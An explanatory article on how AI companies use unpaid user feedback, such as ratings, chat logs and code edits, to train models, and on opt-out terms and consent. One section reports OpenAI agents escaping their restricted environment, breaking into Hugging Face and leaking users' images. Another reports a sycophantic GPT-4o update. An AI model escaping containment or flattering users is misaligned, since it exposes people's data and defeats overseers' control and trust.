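# Unpaid User Feedback as Training Labor for AI Models

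## How a chatbot is trained and where its users come in

Unpaid user feedback is material that people produce when they use AI chatbots and coding assistants, and that the companies behind those products can use to train later models. Some of it is deliberate, such as a thumbs-up under an answer. Much more comes from ordinary conversations, including the corrections and repeated requests that people type when an answer falls short. AI companies pay contractors for similar judgments, but they do not pay users.

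The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and three of the largest developers acknowledge in theirs that user interactions can be used in training. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it used data from people's interactions with its other products, and it names ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that chats and coding sessions may enter training if the user has pressed a feedback button or otherwise allowed it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists user chats with the Gemini apps among the sources.

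None of the three summaries gives a quantity for user data, so people outside the companies don't know how much of a current model comes from its users. AIAL, a Dublin research group, found 80 such summaries and has graded most of them from A+ to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives these three a C or C+ for transparency. The training method is much better documented, and it shows where a user's reaction could have an effect.

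### Learning from text, then from examples

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining text contained more than 10 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful. If someone types in a question, the model may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

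Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the template for the whole post-training sequence. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Datasets for this stage have since grown. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the openly documented model Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other models.

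The drawback of fine-tuning on human examples is that someone must first write good answers. Lambert points out that people find it far easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, and the next stage relies on that. This difference also explains why users matter, since many will click on the better of two answers for free, while few would write a good answer for a company without pay.

### Turning comparisons into a score

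The next stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs this number.

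Nobody tells the reward model what the right number is. It has only the pairs to go on, and a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge would pick A 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

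Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the judge chose. If the judge in the example picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the weights barely change. If the judge picked B, to which the model had given a probability of only 18%, the loss is 1.70, and the push moving the two scores towards each other is more than four times as large. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores come to roughly reflect what the judges liked.

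A reward model's scores are approximate. The preferred answer in a pair may still be wrong, because it was only judged better than the other one. Judges also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about as well, with roughly 70% accuracy. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, raises the deeper objection that a single score makes sense only if preferences are stable and consistent. Real preferences drift during labeling, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Developers still use the formula because it is a useful approximation.

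A thumbs-up does not fit a method that compares two answers, because the user has seen only one. There is no losing answer whose score can be subtracted from the winner's, so a company that wants to learn from thumbs needs a different way to turn them into a score.

### Training against the score

Once a reward model exists, the chatbot itself goes through reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less. When people's judgments supply the reward, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form it seeks the model π that maximizes

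E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model π generates, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E stands for the average over many prompts and answers, so the first term is larger when answers score higher. The second term penalizes drift from π₀, a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the old one would rarely have generated.

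The number β controls how strongly the new model is penalized for drifting from the old one. If an answer scores 2.0 and the new model is eight times as likely as the old one to write it, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 8, which is about 2.08. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.21, so the answer keeps most of its reward, but with β at 1, the penalty cancels the whole reward.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it learned from. Without it, training tends to produce odd answers that score well but no person would like. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a third term, which mixed in some of the original next-word training, because RLHF had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

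Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A modest amount of data on people's preferences had improved the perceived quality of the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size, which explains why the industry wants human judgments so much.

### Rewards that need no human judge

People are no longer the only source of reward, and for some skills they are not the main one. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on the code. Lambert calls training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 used it on only about 10,000 prompts, in the final stage of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it the central stage in training its reasoning model R1, and added preference-based reward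 models near the end for general questions. Developers have since kept increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

Where no automatic check exists, a language model can rate the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, people write a list of principles once, and the model then rates its own answers against them. *Training Pipeline*, course slides from Calvin University, says that AI raters are cheaper than human ones but that the trained model inherits their biases. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

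Users' reactions are weighed against many other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether "users like them". OpenAI did not disclose the weights on these signals, which shape the finished model. Still, a human reaction remains the most direct evidence of whether an explanation was clear or advice suited the person who asked, which no test suite can settle.

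### Paid annotators and passing users

An annotator is a person paid to write, rate or compare answers under written guidelines. OpenAI hired about 40 annotators for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Such work is slow to arrange, and a contract can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

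Most of the prompts in that project came from users who were trying out earlier models on OpenAI's Playground website, where a recurring notice told them that the company could use their data to train further models.

| Stage of InstructGPT | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Who supplied answers or judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | customers and contractors | contractors wrote answers |
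| Reward model | 33,000 | customers and contractors | contractors ranked answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | customers only | the reward model scored answers |

Contractors therefore judged answers to prompts that customers had written. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor reading a stranger's prompt has to guess what the stranger wanted, and may guess wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta went further. They argued that expert annotators do not represent a chatbot's users, whose goals and values vary far more, and that developers should train on users' own reactions. They offered this as a premise, but it is plausible, since the person who asked a question knows best what it was for.

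The person who writes a prompt is also the easiest to flatter with the answer. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether that person should judge the answers at all. The risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's experience gives this concern some support. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more sycophantic, probably in part because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

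Unlike annotators, users also have no guidelines and no duty to respond. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as usually a bare yes or no, sometimes adversarial, and sparse. About 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart. A company with many millions of users can still collect a lot of feedback at that rate, but it comes from a small, self-selected group.

Developers use training data from both paid contractors and users. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists paid contractors and users who had opted in as sources. It is harder to tell what each group contributed. A user who clicks on one of two answers cannot see whether the click will help train the next model or only help the company decide which of two finished models to release. Lambert notes that how clicks are used depends on the application.

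### Ratings, conversations and corrections

Developers receive three kinds of material from users: ratings, conversation logs, and corrections. Users rate answers by clicking a thumb or heart, or by choosing between two answers. Conversation logs contain the prompts, the replies, and whatever the user did next. Users make corrections by stating the right answer in the chat or by editing the text or code the model produced.

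Feedback can also be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgment that somebody infers from the user's behavior, such as accepting a code suggestion, rephrasing a request or leaving. Researchers draw this line in different places. Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, but it is explicit by the definition above, because a user who holds a finger on a message and selects a heart is plainly giving an opinion.

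Corrections fall between explicit and implicit feedback. A user who tells a chatbot that it has the date wrong is correcting it deliberately, but as part of the conversation, so a developer has to find the remark in the log and work out what it implies. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, puts direct edits in a separate category, corrective feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats remarks typed into the chat as implicit and sorts the negative ones into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information.

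Estimates of how much feedback the logs contain vary widely. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. It classed 82% of the follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations closely and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. The estimates differ partly because 75 of those 109 conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had assembled as examples of feedback. The studies also define feedback differently, and a request for more detail counts as negative in one scheme but can count as neutral in the other. Both studies found that praise was rare. Satisfied users mostly move on to their next request, so the logs contain far more complaints than praise.

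The use of this material raises several questions, starting with which reactions products record, what users have agreed to, and how a click becomes a reward or a complaint during a chat becomes a training example. Training on approval might make models more useful or merely more pleasing, and it is not obvious whose tastes they acquire when most people never press a button. Other questions are whether giving feedback is a form of labor, what it is worth to the company that receives it, and whether users should be paid for it or have some collective say in how companies use it.

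## What AI products record about their users' reactions

### From a click to a record

A thumbs-down is useful for training only if the company stores it with the prompt and the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to shorten a job application, gets back a version that leaves out their most recent job, and clicks the thumbs-down. The smallest useful record would contain the request, the application, the shortened version and the rating. If the user had spent the previous ten messages explaining what the employer wanted, a developer would also need those to see what was wrong with the answer.

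Companies describe these records only in general terms. Anthropic treats a click on a feedback button as permission to train on "chats and coding session data", so a click can let it train on the surrounding conversation as well as the rated answer.

Chatbots also collect users' reasons for their ratings. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented the feedback buttons in ChatGPT. In May 2023, clicking either thumb opened a window where the user could type a comment and tick boxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, a thumbs-down brought up a list of ready-made complaints instead. When users requested a second answer, ChatGPT prompted them to rate it as better, worse or the same. By 2024 it sometimes showed two answers and prompted the user to choose one, which yields a preference pair.

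According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI trained reward models on users' feedback about false statements in ChatGPT, combined with other labeled comparisons, and these reward models made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

A stored conversation may also come with information from earlier ones. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that human reviewers of ChatGPT conversations sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used the chatbot for and, in some cases, where they may live. Cox describes these summaries only for conversations that OpenAI sent to reviewers, so OpenAI may not store one with every thumbs-down.

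### What the buttons leave out

Cooper and Zafiroglu, who work at the Australian National University, also surveyed ChatGPT users in May 2023 to learn who gave feedback and why. They posted the survey on social media and in forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and recruited more people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person saw only some of the 45 questions, and 526 people gave usable answers. The Prolific respondents earned the equivalent of £9 an hour, or about 78 pence for a survey of median length, to answer questions about giving feedback, which OpenAI does not pay for.

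Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were the most common feedback method, used by some 76% of respondents, while 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original and only 29% had typed a comment. The researchers sought out people who had given feedback, and their sample was young, mostly male and unusually familiar with AI. About one in five had worked in AI or a related field. The feedback figures therefore do not describe ChatGPT users in general.

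The survey asked the 152 people who had typed comments why they had done so. Their most common main reason was to contribute to AI development, and the least common of the listed reasons was to express social or ethical concerns. Only 11% recalled any follow-up from OpenAI.

Cooper and Zafiroglu then analyzed what the interface made easy, difficult or impossible. A person had to send ChatGPT a prompt before rating anything, so people who were affected by the product but didn't use it could not give feedback. A teacher whose students hand in chatbot-written essays, for instance, has no way to rate them. Each user rated answers alone, and a group such as a patients' association could not submit a shared view. Users also could not revise a rating, even if they gave a thumbs-up to a confident answer and learned a week later that it was false.

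When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a contest for free-form reports of possible risks and harms, and offered winners $500 in API credits. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the company has since narrowed how users can give feedback, first to comment windows and then to single buttons. In their view, this design encourages quick, individual judgments of performance and discourages questions about what the technology should be for.

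Their survey only weakly supports the claim about steering, because the researchers didn't compare the interface with any other design. People who comment on software may care most about whether it works, and the comment window did accept ethical objections. The absence of certain functions is easier to establish, since anyone could check whether the interface let users change a rating or submit one as a group. OpenAI may have changed the buttons since the researchers last looked, in May 2024.

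### What a coding assistant records

A coding assistant works inside the program where people write software, so it can record many reactions that users didn't intend as feedback. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, offers Copilot, which suggests code as the user types and answers questions in a chat. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it would train on interaction data from Copilot's individual plans from April 24, unless users opted out. GitHub also listed seven kinds of data it may collect for this purpose. Most are easy to match to a type of feedback, although the list doesn't group them that way.

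| What GitHub may collect | What it can tell a developer |
|---|---|
| Suggestions that the user accepted or modified | Implicit feedback, and a correction if the user changed the code |
| Prompts and code snippets shown to the model | What the user asked for |
| Code around the cursor | What the suggestion had to fit |
| Comments and documentation that the user writes | What the code is supposed to do |
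| File names, repository structure and navigation patterns | How the project is organized and how the user moves through it |
| Use of features such as chat and inline suggestions | Which kinds of help the user turns to |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Explicit feedback |

Ratings are only one of the seven items. A programmer who never clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down still gives GitHub a judgment by keeping a suggestion, and a more detailed one by keeping it and changing two lines.

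In its list of exclusions, GitHub states that it does not use the content of private repositories "at rest", and explains that it chose those words deliberately. A repository is the collection of files that make up a project, and a private one is visible only to people the owner has invited. "At rest" means that GitHub won't train on these files merely because it stores them. But when a programmer works on them with Copilot switched on, Copilot processes some of the code with each request, and GitHub may train on what it processes.

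GitHub leaves out data from its business and enterprise plans and from enterprise-owned repositories. It may share the rest with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside suppliers of AI models.

During the previous year, GitHub had trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees, who were on salary when they supplied it. It reports "meaningful improvements" from this training, including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but published no figures. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that users keep, so it is itself a measure of user reactions.

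### Paid readers of unpaid prompts

People read some of the stored conversations. In September 2026, Cox of the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, in work known as Project Lily. The site had seen leaked instruction guides, internal messages and actual prompts. OpenAI confirmed that contractors review users' conversations when it explained to the site how it prepares the conversations for them.

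A contractor chooses a task on a dashboard, reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several of ChatGPT's answers. One guide defines an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. Other documents show contractors trying to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

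OpenAI divided the work in much the same way for InstructGPT, whose contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted. The written summary in Project Lily looks like an attempt to make that guess explicit. The memory summary may also help, because a contractor can judge a medical explanation more easily knowing that the person asking is a nurse. It also gives the contractor more information about a stranger's life.

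OpenAI pays contractors for rating work that uses prompts written by unpaid users. A user can therefore contribute to this work without rating anything. OpenAI could pay people to invent prompts instead, but invented prompts are a poorer guide to what people actually ask.

Many users probably don't know that contractors may read their conversations. In some of the prompts that 404 Media saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the contents, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review to improve its models.

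OpenAI's reply focused on privacy. The dashboard doesn't show usernames, and the company told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and that it can remove too much or too little from short texts. Under the instruction guide, contractors must escalate any task that contains personal information, so OpenAI evidently expects some to get through. Even a filter that caught every name could leave in other details that identify a user, such as being the only midwife on a small island.

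### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

OpenAI also keeps user data in the systems where it trains and tests its models, and in September 2026 it disclosed that some of this data had leaked. The disclosure came from a wider review of its agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps. In July, the company had revealed that some of its agents had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It has since published its findings on a page titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

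OpenAI updated the page on September 25. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the update, the company found that agents in its research environment transmitted training and evaluation data while using outside services. The vast majority of the data did not come from users, but in 53 instances agents uploaded users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI persuaded the hosts to remove most of the images.

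The images that OpenAI's agents posted online came from stored user data that OpenAI had set aside for developing its models. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that the images came from ChatGPT users whose data was eligible for training because they had not opted out. According to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the agents had access to the images because OpenAI relies on anonymized user data for part of its training. OpenAI's phrase "training and evaluation data" does not specify whether a given image was meant for training a model or testing one.

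Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reported that OpenAI called the episode "not an appropriate use of this data". Before training, the company removes account details and then uses its filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. A photograph can identify someone without containing any of these, and OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people. It also declined to say when its agents had posted them, except that it was before it introduced new safeguards.

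The account details had been removed, and OpenAI said that it cannot link the images to the accounts they came from. This protects users from anyone who finds an image, but it presumably also prevents the company from telling the people concerned that their pictures were online.

### What the companies disclose about user data

The system cards that developers usually publish with new models mainly cover the models' abilities and safety tests, and contain little about users' contributions to training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the origin of the training data in a single sentence. It mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering that reduces personal information, and the section doesn't name users as a source of data.

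Other OpenAI cards are more specific. The list of sources for GPT-5.6 begins with publicly available information on the internet. For the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This wording groups unpaid users with paid trainers, so a reader cannot separate their contributions.

The Astra system card does not mention user data, but OpenAI acknowledges using such data in its EU training summary for the same model, dated one day earlier, and indicates that they cover text, images, video and audio.

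The EU form has companies state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model itself, and whether they trained on interactions with their other products or services. OpenAI answered no to the first question and yes to the second for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic answered yes to both for Claude Opus 5. The companies may have read the form differently. The public can't have used either model before its release, but Anthropic notes that it may train on its employees' use of internal versions, which could explain its answer to the first question. Anthropic reports that the user data was only text, although it also trained the model on images.

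Companies don't have to state on the form how much user data they used, which helps explain why the summaries give no amounts. They report the total amount of text, images, audio and video in very broad ranges, but the part about users covers only the products and the types of content. They don't have to reveal whether they trained on conversations, ratings or corrections, or at which stage. Anthropic volunteers that its text includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say whether the preferences came from users, contractors or other models. Recent summaries from Meta, Microsoft and xAI are no clearer by the standards of AIAL, which gives them a C or C+ for transparency.

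Some smaller companies state the purpose more plainly. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, tells its customers that it uses data on feature usage and "quality signals" to teach its AI which outputs users like most, though it gives no amounts either.

The lack of detail in the EU summaries matters because, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out, the law is meant to help people exercise their rights, including their rights over personal data. A ChatGPT user can learn from OpenAI's summary that the company may have trained GPT-6 Astra on their conversations, but not whether it kept their thumbs-down or trained the model on ratings at all.

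## What users agree to and how they can refuse

ChatGPT users who want to keep a conversation out of training have to opt out before they start it, because OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. Like most large AI companies, OpenAI may train on people's data unless they opt out. The setting that controls this on personal accounts, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

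### How the terms compare

The 2026 terms for four widely used products differ mainly in how long the company keeps the data and what happens to older conversations.

| Product | Default on personal accounts | How to refuse training | How long the company keeps chats | Effect on earlier chats | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on | Turn off the switch, or file a request in OpenAI's privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | None | No training by default |
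| Claude | The user must choose; the 2025 pop-up had training preset to on | Privacy settings | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training | Exempt from the consumer terms |
| Gemini | Training on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes this; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | None; chats that reviewers have read stay for up to three years | No training without the customer's permission |
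| GitHub Copilot | Training on since April 24, 2026 | Privacy settings | GitHub's announcement gives no period | None; collection stops from that point | Exempt |

Three other large chatbots had similar terms in 2025. Microsoft trained on signed-in users' chats with consumer Copilot in most countries unless they opted out, and it exempted business accounts. Its opt-out reached further back than the others', because Microsoft promised to exclude a user's past conversations from later training too. Elon Musk's xAI trained on Grok conversations unless the user changed a setting. Meta gave people in the European Union a form for objecting to training on their chats with Meta AI, but offered Americans no equivalent.

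Turning off the main training setting does not always cover everything a product collects. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own control, and Codex has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the user's coding environment. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even if those users have opted out. It says that this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The simplest way to keep a single ChatGPT conversation out of training is to open a temporary chat, which OpenAI may store for up to 30 days for safety purposes but does not train on.

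Google has a broader exception. It tells Gemini users that it may process their chats to create anonymized data for improving its services, regardless of their activity settings. It also still uses chats for safety purposes when Keep Activity is off, and human reviewers may help. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, so the reviewed copies remain after the user deletes the originals.

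Courts can also override a company's retention rules. For part of 2025, a court order in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including ones that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), this obligation ended on September 26, although the newspaper was still demanding a specific set of data from the preceding months. The order gave OpenAI no new permission to train on the conversations.

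### A thumbs-up can undo an opt-out

People who have opted out of training can still rate ChatGPT's answers. If they do, OpenAI may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback", according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For example, if someone spends an hour asking about a parent's dementia, then asks for a soup recipe in the same conversation and gives it a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the questions about dementia too.

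OpenAI mentions the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons only as an example of feedback, so choosing between two answers might have the same effect as clicking them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* points out that many people give a thumbs-up just to be polite, and advises anyone who cares about the opt-out not to use the buttons.

Anthropic and Google have similar rules. Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic may still process some content from people who have opted out. Its 2025 policy listed conversations flagged for safety review and material users had reported through its feedback buttons. Anthropic keeps such feedback for five years, the same period that applies to users who allow training. Google promises not to train on Gemini chats with Keep Activity off "unless you choose to send Google feedback", according to its privacy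 notice as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google keeps feedback data for up to three years (ConductAtlas, *Feedback data retained up to three years*).

GitHub seems to make no exception for ratings when users opt out of training. It excludes all interaction data from those users, and that category includes ratings. Read literally, this means a Copilot user can opt out and keep rating suggestions without releasing anything for training.

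The exception has a reasonable purpose, since ratings are of little use without context, and clicking the button is a deliberate act, unlike leaving a default setting unchanged. But a thumbs-up expresses an opinion about one answer, and nothing about the symbol suggests that it overrides an earlier refusal for dozens of other messages. OpenAI could warn opted-out users when they click, or ask them which messages to include. It would probably receive fewer ratings, but users would know which messages they were sending.

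### Businesses get the opposite default

OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, the interface that lets other companies build on its models, unless the customer opts in. An organization can choose to share feedback, evaluation data, or inputs and outputs, and can set these choices for a single project or for the whole organization. On a personal account, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is enough to release the conversation for training.

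The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot set different training terms for organizations and individuals. An organization has confidential information to protect, often has lawyers who read the contract, and can move hundreds of accounts elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. An individual subscriber can cancel but has almost no power to negotiate. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, Claude Max and Copilot Pro+ get the same training terms as people with free accounts. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an anonymous site critical of the industry, is therefore only partly right to argue that privacy now depends on how much the customer pays.

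Whether a chat is used for training by default depends on the type of account, not the type of work. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a personal ChatGPT account is subject to the default for personal accounts, even if the law firm has a business account that would have protected the contract. Because business users mostly stay out of training, the ratings that reach the companies come disproportionately from people with personal accounts.

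### Anthropic asks its users to choose

Anthropic used to have the opposite default for individuals. According to Wheeler, until the policy changed in August 2025, it trained on consumer conversations only if users had explicitly enabled this. On August 28, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow this. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window.

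Users who allowed training also agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions. If a user resumed an old conversation, its earlier messages presumably came under the new terms too. Users could postpone the decision, but after the deadline they had to decide before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic moved that deadline from September 28 to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

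Anthropic's pop-up about training on users' chats drew criticism. The news report *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes a window with a headline about updated terms and a large black "Accept" button. The training toggle appeared below in smaller print and was already on. Users in a hurry could easily click "Accept" without noticing that they had also agreed to training. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, and it did, but the layout made agreeing much easier than refusing. Anthropic could easily have avoided this problem with two equally prominent buttons, one for each answer.

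Anthropic has revised its privacy policy twice since then. In January 2026 it made minor changes, including adding a link to a policy on health data. In July it added details about connected apps, identity checks and research studies. Anthropic mentions no change to the training choice or the five-year period in its summaries of these revisions, and in the July summary it repeats that users control whether it trains on their conversations.

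### GitHub returns to training on users' code

In the spring of 2026, GitHub returned to training on Copilot user data by default. It had originally trained Copilot on user data but later stopped, according to Roboin Blog's *GitHub to use Copilot data for AI training from April 24* (2026). GitHub announced the new policy by email and on its blog in late March, about a month before it took effect.

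Anthropic's users had to answer a question before they could continue, whereas GitHub enrolled anyone who didn't opt out, including programmers who missed its email. GitHub was more careful in other respects. People who had already refused to let it collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out automatically. GitHub also promised that people who refused would keep every Copilot feature, and that their refusal would apply to affiliates such as Microsoft.

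The new terms give GitHub and its affiliates a license to train on users' prompts, the surrounding code and Copilot's suggestions. Users still own their code. However, programmers often work on code that belongs to an employer or client, and those who do so on a personal Copilot plan may be granting a license they have no right to give. GitHub reduces this risk by excluding repositories that enterprises own, but the exclusion may not cover a freelancer's private repository for a small client.

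### The switch that users found back on

ChatGPT users can opt out of model training through a switch in the app or a request form in the privacy portal. In September 2026, the developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that having both made it seem as if using one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and replied that the company respects a refusal made in either place. OpenAI's documentation also states that either option is sufficient, so Contente's fear was unfounded, though understandable.

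The second complaint, that the training switch turns back on after users turn it off, is harder to resolve. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user reported turning the switch off, noting when, and later finding it on again. The AI Downside describes similar reports in the same thread, including one from a person who had turned it off the previous week and another from someone who found it on after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Other users, several of them in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company took great care to respect people's privacy, but did not explain the reports of the switch turning back on.

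Nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately turned the switches back on, or that it trained on conversations from people who believed they had opted out. The reports come from people who chose to post in a thread about the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Some may have an innocent explanation. A choice made without signing in to ChatGPT applies only to that browser, so the same person would find the switch on in another one. A software fault that resets the setting after an update or a change of plan could also explain several of the reports. Such a fault would still be serious, since OpenAI could then train on conversations the user had meant to withhold. OpenAI could settle the matter for any account by showing its owner a dated record of every change to the setting.

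### What Stanford researchers found in six privacy policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University, compares the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. The researchers wrote questions, based mainly on California's privacy law, about what data each company collects, how it uses the data and what control users have. They then used them to code the companies' documents.

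All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The companies' terms also allowed training on uploaded files and on sensitive information that people disclose in conversation, such as health details. King and colleagues found that the policies often lacked essential information about what the companies do.

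The method is limited because a policy describes only what a company permits itself to do. A company may train on much less than its terms allow, and an outsider can't tell from the documents. The finding about defaults also applies to Anthropic only since its August 2025 change. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* summarizes the finding more cautiously, reporting that nearly all the leading developers train on conversations by default and that this leaves users to find the setting themselves.

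The study is old for this field, but the practice has not become rarer since. GitHub adopted the same default a year after the study's cutoff date, and ConductAtlas has found 277 platforms with clauses about opting out of model training.

### Do users really consent?

Leaving a setting on is weak evidence that someone agrees to what it allows. Ethicists and lawyers often use a stricter standard, under which consent should be informed, specific, free and revocable. This means the person should understand what they are agreeing to, agree to that particular use, be able to refuse without a penalty, and be able to change their mind later.

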